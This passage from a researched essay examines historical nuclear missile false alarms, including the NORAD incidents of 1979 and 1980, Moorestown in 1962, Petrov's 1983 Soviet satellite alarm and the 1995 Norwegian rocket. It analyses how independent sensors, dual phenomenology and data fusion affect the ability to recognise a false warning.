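The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test of new warning software on an off-line backup system, involving hundreds of artificial launch messages. A tape may well have held the data, since the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had been transmitted in error, but there is no evidence that anyone picked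 up the wrong tape.

Investigators never established how the test data entered the live system. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force chief of staff that after four months of work and a final test on 14 February 1980, a review board still could not reproduce the failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. Staff could have prevented a repeat of a simple loading mistake by handling tapes more carefully, but because the transfer was unexplained, the only reliable protection was to keep test data off the live computers. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request had failed for lack of money.

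The reported time of day is also doubtful. Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Gates added that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom phoned to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a different call, which Odom received at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, about the falling rocket body that the Oregon radar had reported as a missile. Gates's story may therefore combine memories of more than one alarm.

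### Stray 2s on the line

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip in the multiplexer replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The errors were random, both in which digits changed and in which command posts received them.

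The first sign of the fault came on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Brown to Carter. At nearly the same moment, the alternate centre showed a different number. Officers took no alert action, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned six days later and lasted about half an hour. The approximate times below come from Brown's memorandum, the Senate report and *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper.

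| 3 June 1980, Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:26 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| 2:27 | Bomber crews hurry to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:32 | The same display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles, attributed to the northern radars |
| 2:38 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference, and 220 intercontinental missiles appear, marked as already landed |
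| 2:51 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference, and Pacific Command orders its airborne command post to take off |
| 2:53 | NORAD's assessment is that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | The conference ends |
| 2:59 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Strategic Air Command had phoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD's staff replied that they saw no missiles. The 2s never reached NORAD's own displays because the multiplexer was on the route to the other posts, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to those posts.

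Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that three clues convinced the duty crews within minutes that the attack was not real. The most direct was that no sensor had reported an attack. Brzezinski (1980) sent Brown a fact sheet confirming that the sensors wired directly to the posts had shown no hostile missiles. The satellites mattered most when the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, because they should have detected the launches first and only NORAD received the northern radars' data directly.

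The figures also followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. The count rose from two missiles to 200 within seconds, fell to zero, and then rose to 2,020 missiles of another type. The Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed, although nobody had reported an explosion.

Finally, the posts were seeing different attacks, which random faults would be likely to cause. As a simplified calculation, suppose a display has a four-digit field for each of the two missile types, as Phillips describes, and the fault is equally likely to leave a 0 or write a 2 in each place. Each field can then show 16 numbers, giving 256 combinations for the two fields. Two posts would show the same combination only one time in 256, whereas in a real attack their displays should nearly always match. The officers could tell from the mismatch that the displays were wrong, but they still needed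 the sensors to determine whether missiles were coming.

Human error caused some of the confusion. The talking paper records that Atlantic Command incorrectly reported signs of submarine missiles during the threat assessment conference, which briefly seemed to confirm the attack. The Pentagon's duty officer had called that conference to end the incident by letting everyone know there was no threat. But calling it set off other procedures, and Pacific Command's aircraft took off about seven minutes later, after NORAD had dismissed the attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The emergency aircraft near Washington taxied into position but did not take off.

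On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to reproduce the fault, and the fault recurred. That afternoon Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and bomber crews again started their engines. A program that technicians had installed to catch the error did not stop it. NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false number. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers did not raise this alarm to a threat assessment conference.

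Engineers from Ford Aerospace, which had supplied part of the system, concluded that the chip was responsible, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. The evidence that the chip was at fault is good but circumstantial. All three incidents occurred with the same computer configuration, and the false numbers appeared only on the route that passed through the multiplexer.

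### Before and after the branch

Soon after the 3 June alarm, Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected. Brzezinski replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that they were, but that the connection had apparently not made them behave the same way. The two alarms differed because their errors entered at different points.

The simulated attack data of November 1979 entered NORAD's computers before the point where data split between its own screens and its outgoing messages. All four posts therefore displayed the same error, and their displays together gave no more evidence of an attack than one alone. An officer who phoned the other three posts would have heard the same numbers and might have grown more confident. The shared-cause fraction for such errors is close to 1 among the displays. Only data that had never passed through NORAD's computers could have contradicted the displays.

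The June error occurred when NORAD transmitted data to the other command posts. NORAD's own display was correct, so a phone call could expose the fault. Comparing the displays at any two of the other posts could also expose it, but only because the chip happened to corrupt each line at random. If a programming mistake in the multiplexer had written the same 2s into every message, the posts in Nebraska, the Pentagon and Maryland would all have shown the same false attack, and only NORAD's screens and the direct sensor lines would have contradicted them.

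An error can also start in a single sensor's computer. On 21 June 1978 the Pentagon held a threat assessment conference for seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer mistake at the PARCS radar. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, and satellites and other radars should have reported the missiles long before. Operators can therefore detect a false alarm from the order in which sensors report, as well as from whether the sensors agree. Order is a poor check on satellite alarms, however, because satellites are supposed to report first.

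### What the repairs could stop

Soon after the November alarm, Brown told Carter that a repeat was no longer possible because staff could not connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data had twice passed through the system as real. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), staff were verifying a new Pave Paws radar on 5 March when its computer treated a simulated target as a real one. On 6 March, during a test of the satellite warning system, an operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and the station sent test data as real. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator, but William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, blamed an incorrect order from the control station at Buckley.

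Neither event led to a military reaction. Everyone involved in the satellite test had received 72 hours' notice, and the officers recognised the error at once. Brown's precautions had made test data easier to recognise but had not kept it out of the live system.

After the June alarms, NORAD made more substantial changes. The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that these changes should prevent both kinds of alarm. The table compares the changes with a wider range of failures.

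| Change | Errors it would stop or expose | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test centre, costing $16 million | Test data escaping from software trials on NORAD's live computers | Test data sent from a sensor site, and equipment faults |
| Programs that compare each outgoing message with its source | A fault in preparing messages, as in June 1980 | False data already present in the source |
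| A display and alarm at NORAD for outgoing warnings | Numbers that the other posts see and NORAD does not | A false attack that also appears on NORAD's screens |
| Line checks that contain no missile counts | Stray digits that turn a routine check into an attack | Wrong digits in a genuine warning message |
| Comparison with direct sensor data before bomber crews move | Errors confined to NORAD's computers or transmission lines | Errors in the sensors or their ground stations |
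| A permanent voice line between the posts | Displays that disagree | A false picture that every post shares |

The test centre dealt with the weakness that the November alarm had exposed by letting programmers overload and break software without any route to a live display. It was a working equivalent of the 427M system, physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain, and it began limited operation on 29 September 1980. It could not have prevented either of the March errors, because the data behind them entered at the sensors' end. A flaw that passed every test could also still go into service.

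The new line-check format was the simplest repair and perhaps the most effective against the June fault. The new check messages had no field for missiles, so a corrupted one could no longer look like an attack. NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a digit changes in transit, the two numbers almost always differ. The check misses errors that occur before the sender calculates the number. If a chip has already changed a 0 to a 2, the number will match the wrong digit and the message will pass.

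Comparing warnings with direct sensor data was the only change that would have helped against both alarms. Until June 1980 the duty officer in Nebraska was instructed to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, which is why crews ran to their aircraft on 6 June, three days after everyone had learned of the fault. Under the new instructions the officer would, in most conditions, first compare NORAD's warning with the sensors' own data. This protects against errors in the computers but not errors in the sensor data. On 6 March the false data came from the satellite ground station, so the direct satellite line could have carried the same error. Officers would then have had to wait for a radar to contradict it.

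NORAD also moved its main warning work to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which reduced the chance that one design flaw would affect both machines. However, NORAD lost some displays it used for detailed attack assessment. Other shared weaknesses remained. One segment of the 427M system handled all of NORAD's communications, and GAO called it the most critical element. The auditors also found that the complex urgently needed an uninterruptible power supply, which they had recommended before, to protect its computers.

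### Separate lines through one station

Duplicate lines had already failed together on the night of 24 November 1961, when all communication between NORAD and Strategic Air Command went dead. The failure cut the bomber headquarters off from the northern missile-warning radars. The two commands had several supposedly independent routes, including commercial telephone circuits. Officers could think of only two explanations, an enemy attack or a simultaneous failure of every route, and the second seemed very unlikely. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. Strategic Air Command then reached a B-52 in flight near Thule, Greenland, whose crew radioed the radar station there and learned that nothing had happened.

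All the telephone and telegraph routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. This account comes from a list by Phillips, who writes that where sources disagreed he followed *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied accidents in the US nuclear forces. Phillips also reports that a technician at a New York air base later remembered the order arriving there as the highest level of alert, at which bombers would fly directly to their targets. This is much weaker evidence than the rest because Phillips had it from one reader many years afterwards.

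The officers in 1961 knew how many lines there were but did not know that the lines met at a relay station. They treated the line failures as independent, which is the same mistake as multiplying the probabilities of two alarms that share a cause. Strategic Air Command found the answer by using the radio on the B-52, the only link that did not pass through the relay station.

By 1968 NORAD could learn of an attack on the warning station at Thule by direct radio, by radio relayed through a bomber overhead, or from a "bomb alarm" that would signal the flash of a nuclear explosion. On 21 January that year the bomber caught fire, its crew baled out, and it crashed on the ice seven miles from the base. The high explosive in its nuclear weapons went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Phillips argues that a nuclear explosion would have silenced both radio links and triggered the bomb alarm,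 just as an attack on the station would have.

During the power failure in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, the bomb alarms across the region should have turned yellow, meaning out of contact. Because of circuit errors, two in different cities turned red, meaning a nuclear burst, and the federal emergency planning office's command centre went on full alert. The two red signals looked like independent reports of an explosion, but both resulted from the same blackout combined with hidden wiring faults.

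### The Moorestown report

A test tape did contribute to an earlier false alarm, during the Cuban missile crisis. North America's missile-warning radars faced north, so in October 1962 the United States hurriedly turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba. Sagan called this a "quick fix", according to *The Role of the Morristown* (2012).

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at Moorestown were running a tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and told NORAD by telephone that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. Other radars with overlapping coverage should have confirmed or contradicted the report, but they were not working. The operators also had no notice that the satellite was due, because the office that normally sent it had other duties during the crisis. NORAD alerted its whole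 command. The predicted time of impact passed without an explosion, and Moorestown then explained the mistake.

The tape and the satellite were unrelated, and either one alone would probably have caused no more than brief confusion, but the crisis had removed the two safeguards that would have distinguished them. NORAD had fewer ways to check this alarm than any of the others. Its officers had no second sensor that could show that no missile was coming, so they had to wait for the predicted explosion.

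A second report that afternoon shows how mistaking the source of a warning can make it more convincing. Operators at a new radar in Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD could not tell that the call came from Laredo and assumed it came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable. Moorestown's staff did not correct the mistake. By the time the report reached NORAD's commander, no impact had occurred, and officers gave it little credence.

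### Normal accidents and human safeguards

Sagan regards the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in a system so complex that small faults combine in unforeseen ways. On this view, blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician is misleading, because another fault will eventually cause a failure in some other way. He also argues that defence officials were reluctant to learn from mistakes and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

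Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, assured Carter that the Pentagon's human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its origin. He wrote that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. He had also defended the bomber alerts. The United States had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but now they waited on the ground, so their crews had to react to any warning, however doubtful. Starting the engines was a smaller step than keeping bombers in the air permanently.

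Brown was less confident in private than this suggests. On 7 June he had told Carter that the incidents weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. By July he was warning that an unrelated malfunction could cause another false alert. Brown and Sagan largely agreed that the equipment could fail again.

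They disagreed about whether people would always catch the failure. Between 9 November 1979 and 6 June 1980, officers recognised six false warnings caused by test data or the faulty circuit, most of them within minutes, and none led to a missile attack conference with the president. This record is good but too short to support the claim of "no chance". Six successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 39% per incident. The case for human safeguards therefore depends on how the officers recognised the false warnings.

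In 1979 and 1980 officers had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment, and in 1961 they had a radio link that avoided the broken relay station. They had no such check on the Moorestown report, and good judgement at NORAD could not have supplied one before 9:02. Human safeguards work when people have an independent source of information. Whether they have one depends on engineering and budgets, which are the organisational matters that Sagan stresses. The refusal to pay for a separate test computer supports his argument, as do the failure of the first software repair and the alarm that NORAD set off while looking for the fault.

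Sagan also points out that a Soviet missile test or a political crisis during one of these incidents could have made officers readier to believe the display. In peacetime, a test was unlikely to coincide with an incident. At the 1980 rate of possible threats, again allowing 5 minutes for each, the chance that one would overlap with a 32-minute incident like that of 3 June was about 1%. Even then, the sensors would have shown only a few missiles, while the display showed hundreds. His concern about a crisis is better founded, because a crisis could make real launches, missing sensors and tired staff more common at the same time, as it did in October 1962.

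The commands appear to have learned something. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, and the emergency aircraft near Washington stayed on the ground. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to alert measures. It is hard to judge how much the new procedures contributed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report declassified in January 2025, describes a conference call on 13 June that made sure every major command understood the procedures, but the government still withholds the passage describing what the commands were to do.

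## Natural events that fool one kind of sensor: the Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite detected infrared light, probably sunlight reflected from clouds over Montana, and software on the ground classified it as American missiles. In the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, the sensors worked correctly and the errors came from the computers behind them. False alarms that begin with a real signal matter to allies who share warning data, because several nations' sensors can detect the same light, echo or falling object at once.

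### Watching the edge of the Earth

The satellites of the Soviet Oko system followed long, narrow orbits. Twice a day, each one climbed almost 40,000 km above the northern hemisphere and came back to within about 600 km of the Earth. These orbits suited the task because, from near the top, a satellite viewed the American missile fields at such a shallow angle that a climbing missile stood out against black space (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Each satellite had this view for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four.

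The shallow angle was also meant to suppress reflected sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, believe that the sensors worked at infrared wavelengths of 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot rocket exhaust shines strongly at these wavelengths, while the water vapour and carbon dioxide in cold air absorb them. Sunlight reflected off the ground at a low angle crosses a long stretch of the lower atmosphere and should fade on the way. The air also delays detection by hiding the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 km at the shorter wavelength, or 30 to 40 km at the longer one.

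American satellites looked down at the whole visible face of the Earth and removed false signals by comparing each patch of ground, about 1 km across, with the same patch 10 seconds earlier and later. A missile would have moved into another patch, but most natural glare would not. The Soviet Union chose its orbit partly because its sensors were weaker, but Podvig gives two other reasons. No ground station on Soviet territory could have communicated with a satellite stationed high over the United States, and the military wanted warning only of a large attack from the American missile bases.

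Oko was unreliable from the start. Only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. The military formally accepted the system in 1982, and seven satellites were operating in September 1983.

### Sunlight over Montana

Shortly after midnight Moscow time, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculated that a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, pointed at the sun. They suggest that there were scattered high clouds above the base. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Engineers had chosen the satellite's viewing angle to weaken reflections, but near the autumn equinox that angle made the reflection far stronger, because sunlight could glance off the clouds towards the satellite as if from a mirror. The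 light also passed through less absorbing air because the clouds were high.

The cloud explanation is a reconstruction that Forden and colleagues describe as a guess. It is consistent with the official finding. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that a high-level commission reportedly blamed the software for processing the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

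The computer reported one launch, then four more within minutes, presumably as different clouds caught the light, and the warning rose to "missile attack". Because all five reports had a single cause, they added much less evidence than the higher warning level implied, just as a second sensor adds little when the shared-cause fraction, β, is high.

### What Petrov could check

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control station south-west of Moscow. His crew tested the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Operators could also visually examine a separate picture from the satellites' sensors. According to an account based on an interview with Petrov, which Bright Star Sound reposted, a real launch appeared on the operators' monitors as a bright, funnel-shaped spot that lengthened until it vanished behind the curve of the Earth.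 The operators found no such spot, and Petrov reported to the early-warning army's command centre that the alarm was false.

The picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, so it was not independent evidence. It still helped, because the software had misread the light and the operators judged the image differently. An ally who received only the message "five launches from Montana" could not have made this check.

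Petrov also had general reasons for doubt. He did not expect a surprise attack, and he knew that the system was new and gave false alarms. Above all, he believed that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, not with five missiles. This reasoning was sound, but it depended on the weather producing only a few false launches. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, an article for the American broadcaster PBS, that the danger would have been much greater if the reflections had produced hundreds of reported launches.

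Soviet ground radars could detect an American missile only once it rose above their horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. For roughly the first 15 minutes after a launch, they would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real, so the lack of detections had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence either way. After that, it would have been strong evidence. If the radars detected 95% of attacks, a continued lack of detections would have cut the odds of an attack about twentyfold. In the popular story, as RFE/RL tells it, Petrov's decision was also influenced by ground radars that still showed no missiles minutes after the alarm. But he told the news agency TASS that he reported the false alarm after two minutes, according to PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), which is far too soon for the radars to have helped him.

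Over-the-horizon radars or a second satellite might have provided other evidence sooner. The Soviet Union had built these radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches on the far side of the world. PIR Center writes that the main warning centre used them to check satellite alarms, but Podvig's history concludes that they never performed as hoped and played no significant role. Seven satellites were in orbit, so more than one could watch the missile fields for most of the day, and one at a different angle might have recorded no glare. Neither Podvig nor Forden and colleagues mention a comparison between satellites in their accounts of that night.

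### Who else would have had to act

Podvig's 2025 paper finds that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. It appears to have passed through the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed by the same route. This contradicts the best-known version of the story, in which Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors and so prevented a nuclear war. Forden quotes Petrov explaining why he refused to pass it on. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, but the military took this one more seriously than most and set up the commission to investigate it.

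Podvig also writes that in peacetime the Soviet launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order, even if the General Staff believed a warning. The political and military leaders first had to agree on a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for an order without giving one. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that, and they might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile or even a single explosion.

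This procedure followed from a decision in the late 1960s, when a government commission rejected launch on warning in favour of absorbing an attack and then retaliating. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, and the radars would have given too little time. On this account, the worst likely result of the 1983 alarm was a preliminary command, and there is no evidence that the General Staff considered one.

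An earlier alarm supports Podvig's view. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China was reported to the General Staff as real. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact, and the leadership never began the launch procedure.

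Podvig's case is strong, but he acknowledges that it rests on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are available. He also accepts that the system made a launch on warning technically possible, though extremely risky. A preliminary command in the tense autumn of 1983 would have removed a physical barrier to launch, and Petrov's report made that command less likely. Even without his report, the lack of radar detections would probably have exposed the error before the predicted time of impact.

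PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, goes further and treats the event as routine. It relies on retired general Vasily Lata, who wrote that the satellites were still on trial and had no place in the chain of command. That claim is hard to reconcile with their formal acceptance in 1982. PIR Center more usefully notes that Petrov's story varied. In some interviews he said he had orders not to use the monitor operators' information, while in others he said their failure to see a missile decided the matter. The evidence for the visual check is therefore weaker than that for the alarm.

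Current Russian policy may be less reassuring. The 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the working procedure has changed little, because the geography that shaped it is the same, but the published texts no longer rule out acting before an explosion.

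### The moon, a falling rocket and two real launches

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty, as Wright (2015) recounts in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent and says that staff woke one of the radar's engineers at home to describe the echoes. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) states that officers quickly understood the report was false. The radar's designers had not considered the moon, so the 99.9% can only have meant that the echoes matched missiles better than any other cause they had considered.

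A radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return. The moon is about 384,000 km away, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds. A radar that has sent more pulses by then can match the late echo to a newer pulse and place the object far too close. In January 1961, according to the Military Wiki, NORAD's commander approved changing the radar's frequency every two seconds. A moon echo would then return on a frequency the receiver was no longer tuned to.

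The spent rocket body of 3 October 1979 was harder to dismiss because it was falling towards the Earth with a position and speed like a missile's. A second radar within range would have tracked the same object and seemed to confirm the attack. Infrared satellites could expose the error, as could a list of orbiting objects due to fall. The operators at Moorestown had no such notice in 1962.

Neither check would have settled the alarm of 15 March 1980, because the Soviet missiles were real. Officers were unsure where one of them would land, and they could have resolved this only by tracking it for longer or by knowing about the exercise in advance.

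### The Norwegian rocket and its lost notice

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole, reached an altitude of about 1,500 km, and was in view of the Russian radar at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula.

Forden and colleagues show how closely the rocket resembled an American Trident, a submarine-launched missile. Its first two stages fell away below the radar's horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon, but then coasted into view behind the rocket, where a Trident's discarded first stage would have been. The fourth stage then matched the height and speed of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the point where a Trident would. Although the rocket was heading away from Russia, its path crossed the route that missiles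 from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded Russian radars just before a larger attack.

According to Podvig's history, Russia's satellites were covering the American missile fields at the time of the launch, so officers could conclude that no land-based missiles were following the rocket. Because the satellites did not cover the oceans, they could not rule out an attack by other Tridents.

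What happened in Moscow is less clear. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for conferring with military leaders and authorising the use of nuclear forces. Forden accepts this and writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch. Podvig co-wrote a 2000 article saying that Yeltsin assessed the alarm directly, but he doubts this in his 2025 paper. None of the informed and disinterested sources he cites confirmed that anyone had activated the terminals, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

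The dispute affects the 2013 fault tree, which based its one-in-three chance of a launch in calm periods on this single decision. If Yeltsin never had to decide, the model has no data for this estimate, and its formula would return to its starting average of one in two. That would raise the estimated risk from each serious alarm in calm periods by half. The increase would come from how the formula treats missing evidence and would not mean that the rocket was more dangerous than people thought.

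Norway had given advance notice of its launches, including the areas of sea where debris might fall. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the warning command centre either. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had previously launched from the site, so past experience did not help. Norway later changed its notification procedure. The United States and Russia also planned a joint centre for exchanging warning data, but Forden reports that American officials thought it could have helped in 1995 only by making the launch notice easier to pass on.

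### When an ally's sensor repeats the error

These events show that an ally's confirmation can mean very different things depending on what caused the first alarm. The table gives the likely results of asking for a second report in each case.

| Event | What was there | Another sensor of the same kind | A sensor using different physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | The rising moon | A similar radar elsewhere might make the same error, but at its own moonrise | Infrared satellites would show no launch, but none were yet in service |
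| October 1979 | A falling rocket body | Another radar in range would track it too | Infrared satellites would show no launch |
| March 1980 | Four test missiles | Would agree | Would agree |
| September 1983 | Probably sunlit clouds | A satellite at a similar angle might agree | Radar would show nothing, but this would mean little for about 15 minutes |
| January 1995 | A research rocket | Another radar in range would track it too | A satellite covering the launch site would detect a real launch |

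For a sunlight error, the distance between two satellites matters more than which nation owns them. The sun's disc is about half a degree wide, so a perfectly flat mirror would reflect a beam that spreads by half a degree, or roughly 370 km at a distance of 40,000 km. Clouds are rougher than mirrors, and if their reflecting surfaces tilt by up to 3 degrees, the light swings by up to 6 degrees either way and the beam widens to almost 9,000 km. In this simplified case, two allied satellites a few thousand kilometres apart could both record the glare, while one 20,000 km away would not. Different software might still prevent one of the two from raising a false alarm. For example, the American method of comparing patches over 10 seconds might reject a reflection that a simpler threshold would accept.

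The Soviet Union seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In 1984 it began to keep an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit, above a fixed point on the equator at 24 degrees west. Forden and colleagues infer that it was meant to guarantee a second, very different view of the missile fields, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. Sunlight could not easily affect all the satellites at once, but a design fault still could have, because the new satellite was of the same design as the others.

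Neither satellites nor radars are always the better check. The Cato Institute points out that space-based sensors reassured leaders during three of the four best-known false alerts, in 1979, 1980 and 1995, but produced the false alarm in 1983.

### Two kinds of physics and the minutes they cost

Dual phenomenology applies this lesson by requiring both satellites and radars to detect an attack before a warning is accepted. The rule would have stopped the alarms of 1960, October 1979 and 1983, provided that the second kind of sensor existed and leaders waited for its data.

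Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning uses up much of the time available to respond. The National Security Archive puts the warning from American infrared satellites at 25 to 30 minutes before impact and that from the northern radars at about 15, so radar could not support the satellites until 10 to 15 minutes after they detected an intercontinental attack. Staff then have three or four minutes to judge whether the warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). If carrying out an order takes another three, as Marsh assumed, the president has eight or nine minutes to decide. The warning radars of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' notice of submarine missiles launched off the American coast, so a commander who waited for radar and then for an assessment would have had four minutes at best.

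Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet satellites could extend the warning from about 15 minutes to 30, while Podvig argues that they gave leaders no more time to decide. Both claims can be true if leaders will act only after radar confirms the attack, because they can use the extra minutes to prepare but must still wait for the radar before deciding.

The rule does not help with harmless launches such as those of March 1980 and 1995, because both kinds of sensor would detect a real rocket. For such launches, advance notice is more useful than another sensor, if it reaches the people watching the screens.

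The rule also fails when one kind of sensor is missing. On 10 May 2001 a fire at Serpukhov-15 cut contact with all four of Russia's working Oko satellites, and the station did not resume operations until August. Until then Russia depended on its radars, with little or no infrared evidence to check them. The satellites that have since replaced Oko can detect missiles against the Earth's surface, but at the end of 2025 observers who track their orbits disagreed about whether four were still working or perhaps only one.

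The rule also does not work well for cruise missiles and bombers. They give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and do not follow a predictable arc, so satellites may not detect them. A government that feared a nuclear attack with these weapons would have to rely mainly on radar or wait.

### Does China require two kinds of evidence?

China now has both kinds of sensor, with several large radars and a set of infrared satellites. The US Department of Defense believes that China intends to be able to retaliate before an incoming missile explodes. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study for the US-based Jamestown Foundation, Richter and Tom (2026) conclude that China probably lacks a firm rule of dual phenomenology.

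The evidence comes from Chinese military writing. A 2015 government white paper and a 2020 military textbook stress rapid response, and the textbook hardly mentions false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical texts on artificial intelligence found more concern about missing an attack than about raising a false alarm. More recently, an official at a missile-force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Chinese researchers mostly propose technical remedies for false alarms, such as combining several radar scans or identifying the natural sources that mislead infrared satellites.

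Richter and Tom are most concerned about data fusion. Chinese researchers, some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, want to combine measurements from different sensors into one verdict, in some cases with machine learning. Fusion can reduce random noise and keep a system working when one sensor fails. But dual phenomenology requires separate reports from two kinds of sensor, and an officer who receives a single high-confidence verdict may be unable to tell whether radar and infrared agreed or one outweighed the other. In 1983, a single verdict could have hidden the most useful fact, that only the satellites had reported anything.

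There is also contrary evidence. A 2021 article in the army's newspaper cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, human control does not guarantee dual phenomenology, since a person can also act on a warning from only one kind of sensor.

Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy makes high confidence impossible and that fusion does not prove the rule is absent. They would change their view if they found that fused results only advised the officers, that separate software assessed each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders discussed false alarms more openly. They see few such signs, so their conclusion is plausible, but it is weakly supported because technical journals publish new methods and seldom describe command-post rules. China has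 released nothing comparable to the American instruction that Hayes analysed, and would have reason to keep such a rule secret if it had one.

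## Counting the same report twice in a network of fusion centres

When a centre fuses several sensors' reports into one verdict, it is hard to tell which sensors agreed. Allies who exchange such verdicts may not notice that all of them rest on the same sensor. They may then double count, treating one piece of evidence as two because it arrived by two routes. This can make one false alarm look like several, even if no second sensor has gone wrong.

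### One alarm that returns twice

Suppose that nations A, B and C share their assessments, and that the odds of an attack are 1 in a million. A's radar raises an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 100, which lifts the odds to 1 in 10,000. B and C have detected nothing, but each passes the alarm on as its own assessment, and both assessments return to A. If A's staff or software treats the three reports as independent, the calculation becomes

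1/1,000,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 1

The calculated chance of attack is now 50%, although the evidence supports only 0.01%. Each returned copy should have a likelihood ratio of 1, because B and C would have repeated the alarm whether or not it was true.

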